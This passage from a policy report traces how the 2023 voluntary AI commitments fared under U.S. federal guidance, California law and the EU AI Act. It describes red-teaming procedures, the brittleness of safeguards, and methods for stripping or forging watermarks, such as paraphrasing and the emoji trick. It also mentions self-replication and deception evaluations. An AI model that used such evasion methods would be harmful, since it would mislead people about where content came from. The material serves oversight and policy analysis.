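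The profile also covers bias, which Biden had left out of the order's interim list of test results. NIST suggests comparing how well a system works for different demographic groups, and red-teaming with prompts that give little context, such as "leader" or "bad guys". A request for a picture of a leader doesn't specify sex or race, so a large sample of a model's pictures shows which ones it tends to produce. The pledge mentions bias and discrimination only as risks that deserve attention.

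The profile offers less on self-replication, which is in the pledge but not among the profile's 12 risks. The 12 also omit escape from human control, which the order gives as an example of a dangerous capability. NIST limited the profile to risks for which there was already evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. A footnote quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but stops just before the part about dangerous capabilities.

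The profile covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. NIST recommends that companies have a plan for testing weapons-related capabilities before they develop a highly capable model, which is earlier than the pledge requires. It also cites research finding that language models gave people planning a biological attack little more help than a search engine. That research covered models available by mid-2024, so its findings may not apply to later ones.

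The profile's advice on model weights is weaker than the pledge. One suggested action is for companies to use established security measures to assess about ten threats, including "model theft or exposure of model weights." It omits the pledge's specific safeguards, such as a program to detect insider threats, so a company that followed only this part of the profile could do less than it promised in July 2023.

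NIST suggests a minimum set of details to record about each incident that outsiders report, such as the system involved, the date and who was affected. This would make reports easier to compare, but it gives outsiders no particular reason to look for flaws, whereas the pledge is about incentives such as bounties and prizes.

The profile also lists more than a dozen things to document about a model, including its limitations, training methods and data quality. This list is more precise than the one in the pledge on public reports, but the action tells companies to document these details, not to publish them. NIST separately recommends sharing the results of pre-release tests with relevant people, such as whoever has the authority to approve the release, which helps a company make a decision but doesn't inform the public.

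### Secure development practices

NIST's second document, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024), extends a NIST framework for reducing vulnerabilities in ordinary software. NIST (2024) published a draft on April 29, took comments until June 2 and released the final version on July 26.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Guideline on the Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI*, the document is for companies that produce models or build systems with them, and for organizations that acquire those systems. The pledge on weights applies only to developers. A hospital that buys an AI system can use the document to decide what to ask its supplier about security.

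The pledge on weights calls for an "appropriately secure environment" but doesn't describe one. A framework of separate practices and tasks gives a company more to check. NIST's later draft on misuse cites this document, along with NIST's general catalog of security controls, as guidance developers can use to judge how likely a model is to be stolen. However, the document covers the security of software and its development, so it is less relevant to the red-teaming pledge, which is mostly about what a model can do.

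### The draft guidance on misuse

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) covers the testing and security pledges most fully. The U.S. AI Safety Institute (AISI), which NIST set up after the order, wrote it. According to Digital Policy Alert, comments on the first draft closed on September 9, 2024. The second draft followed on January 15, 2025.

The draft is about people who deliberately use a model to cause harm. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, and sexual images of children or of real people who haven't consented. The first of its seven objectives is to predict how people might misuse a model, and the last is to publish how the company manages those risks. NIST measures risk against what people can already do with existing tools. If anyone can find the same instructions in a library, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The pledge mentions that models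 could lower barriers to weapons development but doesn't set a baseline.

AISI's draft describes computing power and the number of parameters as useful rules of thumb in some cases, but with an uncertain relationship to a model's capabilities and risks. BIS's proposed rule still used a compute threshold, which is compatible with AISI's view if the threshold only decides which companies BIS sends questions to.

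NIST recommends several protections for model weights beyond those in the pledge. A company could require two people to approve access and guard against anyone copying large amounts of data out of its systems. It should also consider hiring testers to try to break in.

The biggest difference is that NIST ties security to whether development should continue, which the pledge doesn't do. If a model would be safe only while it stays secret, NIST advises companies not to develop it until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. A company that learns the risk has increased should "adjust or halt further development" until it has dealt with the problem.

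NIST added "if necessary" to the title of this objective because not every model is dangerous enough to need such protection. The pledge, however, covers the unreleased weights of every model within its scope, whatever the model can do.

The draft also restores the bounty pledge. NIST recommends that companies set up a program to reward researchers who find flaws, and suggests learning from the bounties software companies already run. The draft goes further than the pledge by recommending a published safe harbor policy, in which a company promises not to sue researchers or restrict their accounts if they act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A safe harbor would partly make up for the uncertain legal protection of people who test chatbots for harmful answers, though it would bind only the company that offered it.

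NIST also restores some of what the order dropped from the information-sharing pledge. The order requires companies to report to the government but not to each other. NIST recommends sharing risk management practices and descriptions of likely attackers with other developers, and passing on verified reports of misuse. It gives more detail about what companies would share in the forum they had promised, but doesn't tell them to set it up.

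The draft advises companies to publish reports that include their testing methods, test results, safeguards and how they selected their training data, as far as they can disclose these safely. Companies would update the reports regularly, for instance with each major version of a model. NIST cites the pledges directly here, suggesting that companies consider aligning their reports with them and with two international sets of commitments. This is useful because the draft covers only misuse, and a company that followed the pledges would also have to report on fairness and on uses for which its model is unsuitable.

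| Pledge | Generative AI Profile | Second draft on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models | More specific on cyberattacks, weapons planning and bias | More specific on how to run a test, but only for deliberate misuse |
| Protect model weights | Less specific | More specific, for models that need protection |
| Reward outside reports of flaws | Gives a standard form for incidents | Recommends bounties and adds legal protection |
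| Publish reports | Lists more details to document | More specific on test methods and data, but only for misuse |

The guidance in AI 800-1 was only advice. Even if NIST had finished the draft, a company could have chosen other practices or ignored it, and no company had promised to follow it. The pledges are also voluntary, but each signatory made them publicly and could face criticism for breaking them.

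### How a test would work

The draft separates tests of what a model can do from red-team tests of whether someone could get around its safeguards. For the red-team tests, it turns the pledge's single promise to draw on "independent domain experts" into a procedure.

Suppose a company wants to know whether criminals could use its model to help them attack a hospital's computers. Under NIST's draft, it would begin by describing the criminals, the steps in the attack and the steps where the model might help. A red team would then test the safeguards roughly as follows:

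1. The company gives the team a specific goal. Since an attack on a real hospital would be illegal, the team might try to break into a simulated network instead. This substitute has to be at least as easy as the real attack, including any difficulty that the safeguards add.
2. It chooses people with the right expertise who are independent of the developer and have no reason to want the test to fail.
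3. It decides how to measure success and rewards the team for achieving it.
4. It makes up for any advantages the criminals have. If they could spend six months on the attack and the team has two weeks, the company might give the team extra access or divide the task into smaller parts.
5. It tells the team at least as much about the model as an attacker could learn, and considers protecting the testers from legal action.
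6. It considers testing the model without safeguards, with them, and inside the finished product.
7. It records the team's goal, expertise, resources, access and time, along with a summary of the results.

The substitute task must be easier than the real attack so that the test doesn't give false reassurance. If skilled testers fail at an easier task, criminals would probably fail at the real attack too, but testers' failure at a harder task shows very little.

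Comparing the model with and without safeguards also helps a company decide what to do next. If the team fails even without safeguards, the model may not be capable enough to help with the attack. If the team succeeds only without them, the company is relying on the safeguards and has a strong reason to protect the weights, since a thief may be able to remove the safeguards. If the team succeeds with the safeguards in place, the company should consider changing or delaying the release.

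The procedure still lets the company decide which criminals to consider and how to measure success, and NIST doesn't set a passing score. So two companies could both follow the procedure and produce results that are hard to compare. NIST acknowledges that methods for measuring misuse risk are still at an early stage and that safeguards are often "brittle", meaning that a reworded request may defeat them.

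### The link to mandatory reports

Under Section 4.2 of the order, NIST's red-teaming guidance was to replace the interim list of test results that developers had to report. The guidance would therefore have helped define a legal duty under the Defense Production Act.

This link applied only to guidance written under section 4.1(a)(ii). The Generative AI Profile was final and included advice on red-teaming, but NIST wrote it under section 4.1(a)(i). NIST connects its guidance on misuse to section 4.1(a)(ii), so that guidance could replace the interim list, but it was still a draft. The two documents that NIST finished on time could not replace the list.

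NIST published the second draft five days before Trump revoked the order, so the interim list very probably applied the whole time the order was in force. NIST was still inviting changes to the draft, which weighs against counting it as guidance that NIST had "developed". BIS doesn't seem to have relied on the drafts. It sent its only known survey six months before the first draft appeared, and the text of its proposed rule on quarterly reports didn't mention NIST's guidance.

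Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser, had expected officials to base their questions on AISI's testing guidance. Each practice in AISI's draft guidance ends with a list of suggested documentation, which officials could easily have turned into questions. For red-teaming, they could have asked who the testers were and how much time and access they had. For model weights, NIST suggests a summary of security measures, which is close to what Biden required companies to report.

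If NIST had finished the draft in the same form, it would have changed which results companies had to report:

- **Weapons:** Tests for chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, missing from the interim list, would have become relevant.
- **Self-replication:** It might have dropped out, because the draft is about people misusing a model and excludes accidental harm.
- **Bias:** Tests for discrimination would probably have stayed outside the duty. NIST had put its advice on them in the profile, which wasn't linked to the reports.

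Each change follows from how NIST divided the subjects between the documents, and nothing suggests that NIST chose this division to control what companies reported. But it split the broad red-teaming pledge between one document with no legal role and another that never acquired one.

### After the revocation

Trump's revocation removed the legal role planned for NIST's guidance but didn't cancel the documents. NIST doesn't need an executive order to publish voluntary advice, and it had also linked the draft on misuse to an act of Congress, the National AI Initiative Act. NIST (2025) announced the second draft on January 15 and set a March 15 deadline for comments. It updated the announcement on February 4, after the revocation, and left the deadline unchanged.

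As of December 2025, Digital Policy Alert listed the consultation as closed. In a March 2026 update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), Werner still called the document a draft and described it as an active initiative as of August 2025. There is no sign of a final version, but neither source is strong enough to rule one out.

Both finished documents were still available from NIST in April 2026, and companies can still use them even though the order that prompted them is no longer in force. NIST updated its record for the Generative AI Profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* by Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024), on April 8, and it continued to list the secure development practices.

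### Voluntary testing by the government

In August 2024, while the first draft of its misuse guidance was open for comment, AISI signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This was a return to voluntary cooperation less than a year after Biden had ordered mandatory reports, but it gave the government access to the companies' models, which the reports could not provide.

Under section 4.2, officials would have read a company's account of its own tests. With access to the model, they could run their own tests, including ones the company hadn't thought of or had chosen not to do. The Defense Production Act gave them no clear power to demand that access. The agreements also closely matched the pledges, in which the companies had promised both external red-teaming and closer work with governments on safety. But the government depends on a developer's willingness to sign. A company with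 something to hide could decline, whereas it couldn't lawfully ignore a subpoena.

In 2025 the Trump administration renamed AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The center continued testing, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for research, best practices and the testing of commercial AI systems.

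On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after release. CAISI had already completed more than 40 such evaluations, some on unreleased leading models. Earlier partnerships had been renegotiated to follow Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Doolpa (2026), a technology news site, identifies those partnerships as the ones with OpenAI and Anthropic.

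The new agreements focus on national security, so the testing is narrower than the 2023 red-teaming pledge, which also covers bias and discrimination. Developers often give CAISI models with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the models can do. This continues part of the approach in AISI's draft on misuse, which recommended testing models both with and without safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings, so the government can examine weapons and cyber risks in ways that most outside testers can't.

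The group of companies has also changed. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the July 2023 pledges, but xAI was in neither group of 2023 signatories. Doolpa concludes that every major American developer of frontier models now takes part, but the five companies it names don't include Meta, which signed in July 2023.

The public learns little from this arrangement. In its announcement, NIST gives the number of evaluations but doesn't name the models or describe the results. It also says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that companies sometimes fix problems CAISI finds. Outsiders can't tell how serious those problems were, or whether a company ever released a model without fixing them.

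## What became of the pledge to mark AI-generated content?

The pledge to mark AI-generated images, video and audio never became a federal requirement for companies. In section 4.5 of the order, Biden told the Commerce Department to study the subject, and Trump revoked the order before the last of the work was due. California and the European Union have since required similar measures, but there is little evidence that they took the idea from the pledge.

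### What the companies promised

In the White House text, the companies promised watermarks or provenance data, along with tools for checking their own content. Each mark would identify the service or model that made the content but didn't have to identify the user.

The pledge doesn't cover text, so a company could let its chatbot write thousands of fake product reviews without marking them. It also exempts content that people can easily distinguish from reality, and content designed to be recognizable as the company's AI, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

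The pledge had two other, less obvious limits. It covered image generators only if they were more powerful than DALL-E 2, though weaker ones could still produce convincing fakes. It also covered only systems introduced "after the watermarking system is developed", and set no deadline for developing one. A company that took three years to build a watermark could release image generators in the meantime without breaking the pledge.

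### What section 4.5 ordered, and how far the government got

The study was broader than the pledge because the order's definitions of "synthetic content" and "watermarking", published in the Federal Register, both include text and cover content from any AI system, however weak.

Biden set out the work in stages, each starting when the previous one ended. The dates below assume that officials used all the time allowed.

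| Task | Who | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on tools for tracking, labeling and detecting content | Commerce Department | 240 days from the order | June 26, 2024 |
| Guidance on those tools | Commerce Department, with the White House budget office | 180 days from the report | December 23, 2024 |
| Guidance to agencies on labeling their own official content | White House budget office | 180 days from the earlier guidance | June 21, 2025 |

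Trump revoked the order five months before the last deadline, so even if everyone had been on schedule, the Office of Management and Budget could still have been working on the labels at that point.

In Section 4.5, Biden asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider changing them in light of the new guidance. A change could have made marking a condition of selling AI to the government, but the council didn't have to make one and had no deadline.

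NIST did much of the study. Its web page *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* dates the public draft to April 29, 2024 and describes the work as a contribution to the Commerce Department's report. The AI Safety Institute announced the final version on November 20, according to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report*. The Commerce Department may have sent its own report to the White House before then, but if it waited for NIST's final version, the guidance on labeling official content wouldn't have been due until November 2025.

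It is unclear whether the Commerce Department ever issued the guidance that was supposed to follow the initial study. NIST's final report doesn't seem to be that guidance, since its stated subject matches, almost word for word, the list Biden set for the study. The labeling rules for official content very probably never appeared under the order, because they depended on guidance that wasn't due until four weeks before the order was revoked.

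### What NIST found

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), also known as AI 100-4, compares the main ways of showing where content came from.

| Technique | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark | Puts a logo or label on the content where people can see it | Often easy to edit out |
| Hidden watermark | Slightly changes pixels, sounds or word choices in a pattern that software can find | People can remove or forge it |
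| Signed metadata | Attaches a record of the content's origin and edits, with a digital signature that reveals tampering | Platforms often strip it out, and the record may be wrong |
| Automated detection | Looks for traces of AI, such as shadows that don't match the lighting | May work well only on content from certain generators |
| Human detection | Has people examine the content, with or without software | Slow and expensive, with mixed accuracy |

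Hidden watermarks in AI-generated text are clever but unreliable. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In one common method, a secret rule sorts the possible next tokens into a "green" list and a "red" list based on the preceding words, and the model chooses green tokens more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but software that has the rule can detect it by counting the green tokens.

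If the two lists are always the same size, ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 green ones, and chance would rarely move that number by more than about 15. If the software finds 140, the text almost certainly has a watermark. But in a text of only 20 tokens, the same share would be 14 green tokens, and about one ordinary text in 17 would reach that by chance. A short social media post is therefore much harder to check than an essay.

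Someone can also remove the watermark by asking another model to paraphrase the text. NIST cites research in which repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20% for texts of about 225 words. In other tests, paraphrasing made little difference to detection in texts longer than about 400 words. A simpler method is to have the model put an emoji after every word, then delete the emojis from its output. The model chose its words with the emojis in place, so the green tokens no longer fit the rule.

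An attacker can add random noise to an image and then use AI to remove it, which also removes the watermark. Researchers have proved that this works on any watermark that changes an image's pixels only slightly. A more secure approach hides a pattern in the random noise from which many image generators start, so that the watermark affects the whole picture. But researchers have removed these watermarks too, when they had enough access to the detector or enough marked images to learn from.

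Forging watermarks may do more damage than removing them. In one study, attackers generated text with their own model, and detectors wrongly attributed 80% of it to another company's watermarked model. If forgeries became common, people would have good reason to ignore watermarks.

Companies promised checking tools, but if each company makes one for its own system only, a person with a suspicious picture may have to try all of them. Companies could instead let anyone build a detector for their watermark, but an attacker could then keep editing a picture until the detector missed it. The pledge doesn't address this trade-off. It is also hardest to keep for models that people can download, because watermarking is usually a separate piece of software that anyone with the code that runs the model can switch off.

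The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry-led group. A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed it since, but the record may still be false. For example, a camera could sign a photo that its own AI had already altered. Social media platforms often remove metadata when people upload files, partly to protect users' privacy. Metadata also generally can't stay attached to plain text when someone copies it from one program to another.

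NIST suggests that hidden watermarks and signed metadata could complement each other. A watermark is more likely to survive when people share a picture, while metadata can hold more information. The pledge did not require companies to use both.

People cannot reliably identify AI-generated content on their own. In a 2023 study, experienced chatbot users correctly identified AI-written answers between 61% and 100% of the time, depending on the language and subject. Another study that year found that people did no better than chance with text, and a 2024 study found roughly the same for images and audio. NIST expected the task to get harder as generators improved.

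NIST concluded that no technique is a complete solution, that researchers had not fully examined how well many techniques work, and that most could be years from widespread use on phones. It also warned that marking can create false trust. A genuine photo with a perfect provenance record can still mislead people if someone posts it with a false caption.

### Why did this pledge lead only to a study?

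Biden ordered companies to report their red-team results, but he ordered a study of content marking. Section 4.5 of the order doesn't give a reason for the difference, so any explanation is partly inference.

The order's text best supports the explanation that the technology was immature. In section 2(a), Biden wrote that his administration would "help develop effective labeling and content provenance mechanisms", which implies that effective ones didn't exist yet. He also asked for a report on the "potential development of further science-backed standards". NIST's findings a year later also fit, though they came too late to influence the order.

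But red-teaming was immature too, and the companies called it "an open area of scientific inquiry" in their pledge. Red-teaming and watermarking probably fared differently because they involve different kinds of duty. A company can report the results of an imperfect test, and officials can take the flaws into account. But companies can't comply with a rule that requires a hard-to-remove watermark if nobody knows how to make one.

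The limits of the Defense Production Act are another likely reason, although no official appears to have given it for section 4.5. The act lets the government demand information, but marking images requires a company to change its product. Officials could still have asked companies to describe how they marked content, but they would have had to argue that this served national defense, which is harder to argue about fake celebrity videos than about biological weapons. The reporting duty also covered the wrong companies, since an image or voice generator trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations can produce convincing fakes.

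Free speech may also have mattered, but this is the most speculative explanation. Under the First Amendment, American courts are wary of laws that force people to say things, and a compulsory label on AI-generated content, which includes satire and art as well as fraud, arguably does that. However, section 4.5 doesn't mention free speech, and the order's opening principles refer to First Amendment rights only in connection with the misuse of personal data.

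### California makes marking compulsory

California passed its AI Transparency Act (SB 942) in September 2024. The act was due to apply from January 1, 2026, but a 2025 law delayed it to August 2, 2026 to match the EU's timetable, according to the National Law Review, a legal news site. Less than two months after the act took effect, lawmakers rewrote much of it in SB 1000. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), reports that the new version became law on September 30 and applied immediately.

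| | The pledge | California's act since September 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Those more powerful than the 2023 frontier | Any generative AI system that the public can use in California |
| Content covered | Audio and visual | Image, video and audio |
| Type of mark | Provenance data, a watermark or both | A hidden disclosure that software can read |
| Information in the mark | The service or model | The provider, the system and its version, the date and time, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content |
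| Checking tool | For the company's own system | For the company's own system, free of charge; a third party may supply it |
| Main exceptions | Content that people can easily recognize as unreal or AI-made | Minor changes such as cropping; some video games; assistive technology until 2029 |

The California AI Transparency Act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users, but SB 1000 removed that threshold. When the act took effect, the penalty was $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

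The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", a standard that NIST in 2024 thought most watermarks could not meet. The act requires the disclosure only where it is technically feasible, so its effect depends largely on how courts interpret that phrase. C2PA admits that people can strip out its metadata, according to TechInformed. One of C2PA's remedies is to keep a copy of the metadata elsewhere and put a hidden watermark in the content that lets software find the copy. NIST similarly suggested combining metadata with watermarks.

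SB 1000 also addresses a simple kind of forgery. *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), a June staff analysis of the bill for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes how someone could run a real photo through an AI system that changes nothing but adds a watermark, then present the photo as a fake. Providers no longer have to mark content if their system has made only minor changes to it, although Morrison Foerster's summary doesn't suggest that they are forbidden to.

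The change that most affects ordinary users is that SB 1000 dropped the original act's requirement for providers to offer users the option of adding a visible label. The bill's author, State Senator Josh Becker, argued that visible labels make people assume anything without a label is real. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that visible labels are the easiest way for people to find out where content came from. Both are right, but a hidden disclosure doesn't help people who don't check for it.

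Later parts of the act address some of that problem. From January 1, 2027, large online platforms must let users see the provenance data attached to content, as SFist's *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (2026) explains. From 2028, phones and cameras must be able to record provenance when someone takes a picture. These requirements go beyond the pledge, which covers only AI-generated content and sets no requirements for platforms or camera makers.

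Providers must also act when they know that a customer has changed a licensed system so that it no longer complies. They have 72 hours to end the customer's license or send a notice, and a customer who receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers don't have to look for violations, so the rule does little to stop someone who downloads a model and quietly turns off its watermark.

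The exemption for assistive technology shows a difficulty that the pledge didn't anticipate. Some people who can't speak use AI voices in everyday conversation. Disability Rights California warned that marking those voices as AI-generated would misrepresent the person's own words and could reveal a disability.

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. It goes further than the pledge and California's act by covering text. It also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) to disclose that the content is artificial, with a lighter duty for art and satire.

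These rules began to apply on August 2, 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving systems already on the market more time to add marks, so some older systems may not have to comply yet.

California's act seems to have influenced how the EU is implementing Article 50. The chairs of the working group on marking, which helped write a European code of practice, said the act played "an instrumental role" in defining and negotiating their rules. Their statement appears in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), a California State Senate announcement celebrating the act, which gives a start date one day earlier than the statute does. Becker told a television station that marking was "now a global standard really because of my bill". The bill can't have led to Article 50 itself, because the EU adopted its AI Act a few months before California passed SB 942.

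### Did either law come from the pledge?

Like the pledge, California's act leaves out text, requires the mark to identify the system, and requires each company to provide a tool that checks for that company's content. The last similarity is the most distinctive, since lawmakers could have asked for one detector that covered every company.

But the resemblance isn't strong evidence of copying. Lawmakers had their own reason to leave out text, since the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered it far less clear how to watermark text than images and video. A company can also recognize its own watermark much more easily than anyone else's. The committee's 2026 analysis describes the act's background at length without mentioning the pledges or the order.

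The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) describes a March 20, 2024 version of the bill that required visible marks, hidden marks and detection tools. NIST published its draft study more than five weeks later, so the study wasn't the original source of these requirements.

In April 2021, more than two years before the pledges, the European Commission proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes. The duty to put machine-readable marks on content came later in the negotiations, so the pledges could have influenced it, but the California and EU statements about cooperation don't mention the pledges.

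The clearest connection between section 4.5 and California's act is an argument for delaying the act. In June 2024, TechNet (2024), a technology trade group, led a coalition letter on SB 942 that favored federal standards over separate state laws. The letter cited Biden's instructions to the Commerce Department and asked lawmakers to let the federal process advance. Two years later, after the order had been revoked, TechNet supported SB 1000 on the condition that lawmakers make further changes.

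## Who drafted the order, and what did they draw on?

White House staff drafted the order with some help from RAND, the research organization whose witnesses had proposed similar rules to the Senate. At least one of the White House officials, Ben Buchanan, had also worked on the pledges. Research published earlier in 2023 had already described most of the dangers that appear in both texts, so the pledges probably weren't the drafters' only source. It is hard to tell how much they took directly from the pledges, because the White House never published its drafts.

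Three explanations could account for the overlap, and each would leave different evidence:

- If the drafters worked from the pledges, the two texts would share wording or an arrangement that appears in nothing earlier, and the differences would look like edits.
- If both texts drew on earlier work, documents from before July 2023 would cover the same subjects, and the order would include some ideas from them that the pledges lack.
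- If one White House team wrote both texts in parallel, the same people would have worked on both at the same time, and drafts of the order from before July 21 would already contain the shared passages.

More than one of these explanations can be true. A single team could have taken the topics for testing from a company's research, agreed on a list with the companies, and then copied that list into the order.

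### What officials said about the two texts

Buchanan gave the plainest account in his June 2024 interview with the Washington AI Network. After describing the pledges, he said that "we built on that" with the order. He then said the order compelled companies to hand over safety information "separate from the voluntary commitments". The remarks are consistent if he meant that the order was the next step in the same policy and added a new duty. He did not say in either remark which documents the drafters used.

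The White House fact sheet of October 30, 2023, describes the order as building on "work that led to" the commitments. Read strictly, this means the preparation for the commitments, not their final text. That would fit better with the order and the commitments sharing groundwork than with the order copying the commitments, although whoever wrote the fact sheet may not have intended the distinction.

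In *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy*, Biden (2023) said that the order built on both the AI Bill of Rights and the companies' commitments. But his speech does not describe the order's text accurately. He said that companies would have to prove their most powerful systems were safe before anyone could use them and share "rigorous independent test results", but Section 4.2 requires neither. Independent testing comes from the commitments, so Biden mixed the two documents.

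Vice President Kamala Harris, who introduced Biden at the signing, said the administration had approached the leading AI companies partly to get them to commit to the principles in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had published in October 2022. She gave discrimination, privacy violations and deepfakes as examples of the problems the blueprint addressed. It could therefore help explain the companies' pledges on societal risks, but it is a less likely source for tests of whether a model can copy itself.

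In *International AI Policy*, a December 2024 interview for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Buchanan also emphasized the blueprint, saying the order made much of its vision more concrete. The G-7 group of leading economies released a code of conduct for AI developers on the day Biden signed the order. Buchanan described that code, though not the order, as "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments".

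In the same interview, Buchanan said, "It was written by the same people." He was answering a question about whether the blueprint and the order seemed to come from a different administration than a 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, not a question about the pledges.

### What the White House was already working on in July

Work on the commitments and the order overlapped. In the July fact sheet, preserved by AGORA, the administration said it was "currently developing an executive order". It repeated this in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), released when the second group of companies signed, 48 days before Biden signed the order.

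The July fact sheet didn't describe what the order would contain. "Developing" could mean anything from an outline to a nearly finished draft, and the reporting duty may not have existed yet. But at least one part of the eventual order was already in progress. The White House said its budget office would soon release draft guidance on how federal agencies should use AI, and Biden then made that guidance one of the order's tasks. Buchanan told The Cipher Brief that the guidance would put many of the blueprint's ideas into practice. This part of the order therefore has a documented origin other than the pledges.

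The fact sheets also show that the White House treated its foreign consultations as one continuous effort. In July, it listed 20 governments that it had consulted about the commitments. In October, it listed the same 20 and the European Union as participants in its consultations on AI governance. Both fact sheets then mention Japan's work in the G-7, Britain's AI summit and India's leadership of an international AI partnership, in that order. The White House clearly reused the July text in October. This is weak evidence about the order itself, since press staff often recycle their own material, but it is what one would expect if a single group managed both projects.

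Buchanan is the best-documented link between the commitments and the order. He became the White House special advisor on AI in June 2023, a month before the first companies signed. He told the Washington AI Network that the White House had invited chief executives in May to discuss the need for commitments and that "we then worked with them on those commitments".

There is less evidence about other people. Elizabeth Kelly, who became the first director of the AI Safety Institute, had worked on the order at the White House, and Buchanan called her a "key partner" in it. He didn't say whether she had also worked on the pledges.

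The dates and Buchanan's role make parallel drafting plausible, but a draft of section 4.2 from before July 21, 2023 would be much better evidence. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public generally can't request a former President's records until five years after he leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030. Some advice to the President can stay closed longer.

### Where the test subjects came from

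The order's interim list of test results and the red-teaming pledge share four subjects, in the same sequence: weapons, cyberattacks, tool use, and self-replication. All four had appeared in print before the companies signed the commitments.

In March 2023, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, a report on the model's risks and the company's tests. It covers weapons, cybersecurity, risky behavior that might emerge in a model, and the model's interactions with other systems. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found them ineffective at it. OpenAI, one of the July signatories, had therefore already let outsiders test for self-replication, the least familiar subject in both lists.

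Senators also heard warnings about weapons and cyberattacks. Matheny (2023), RAND's president, listed the design of advanced biological weapons among AI's dangers in his March 8 testimony. In April, he told senators that large models could help develop "very capable cyber weapons, very capable biological weapons" and disinformation campaigns, according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

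In May 2023, a group led by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind published a paper on evaluating models for extreme risks. His co-authors included researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including carrying out cyberattacks, acquiring weapons, deceiving people, and spreading beyond a developer's control.

These works also help explain why the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions deception. The pledge doesn't list deception among the subjects for testing, so whoever wrote the definition was drawing on something besides the pledges. The idea was already circulating among researchers at the leading companies, as the Shevlane paper shows.

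But neither OpenAI's system card nor the Shevlane paper accounts for the shared sequence. The system card discusses self-replication before interactions with other systems and puts privacy between weapons and cybersecurity. The paper begins with cyberattacks and doesn't list tool use as a separate capability. The pledge and the interim list both use the term "self-replication" and put it after tools. Most likely, the subjects came from earlier research, but the list itself either passed from the pledges to the order or came from a White House draft used for both.

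The interim list's focus on biological weapons might reflect advice from RAND, whose president, Jason Matheny, had emphasized them along with cyber weapons. The overlap is only weak evidence of this, because many other people worried about the same two dangers, and Matheny's third example, disinformation, is in neither list.

Some of the other pledges also had earlier roots. Buchanan credited civil society groups with the idea that companies should publish reports on their models. The White House had also asked for advice. In May 2023, its science office invited the public to comment on national priorities for AI, which produced proposals for both testing and an order:

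- The Center for American Progress (2023), a liberal think tank, urged Biden to issue an executive order on AI "immediately". It submitted its letter on July 7 and also wanted the AI Bill of Rights to become binding law.
- The Center for a New American Security published its advice on July 20, the day before the companies signed. In CNAS's *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”* (2023), its experts recommended risk assessments and evaluations around the release of the most advanced models.

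These submissions show that officials were receiving such proposals before July 21, but not that they used them.

### RAND's part in section 4

The best evidence of outside drafting concerns RAND. On September 13, 2024, Senator Ted Cruz of Texas asked Matheny to explain the organization's role. His letter, from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), where he was the senior Republican, gives three accounts of what RAND did:

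- Matheny acknowledged, days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it.
- A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions.
- The news organization Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in section 4.

According to all three accounts, RAND contributed to the order, so that is fairly certain, but they disagree about how much. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because a think tank can send officials several pages of proposed wording and call them initial recommendations. Without RAND's drafts, outsiders can't tell how much of its wording ended up in the order.

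Cruz also argued that the order included all six recommendations from the September 19, 2023 Senate testimony of Alstott, the RAND witness who had suggested the 10²⁶ threshold. By then, the White House had been developing the order for at least two months. If Alstott's colleagues were already sending drafts to officials, the testimony and the order would naturally resemble each other, and the testimony wouldn't be an independent source. If they weren't, officials could simply have read his public testimony. The match is therefore weaker evidence of RAND's role in the drafting than RAND's own statements are.

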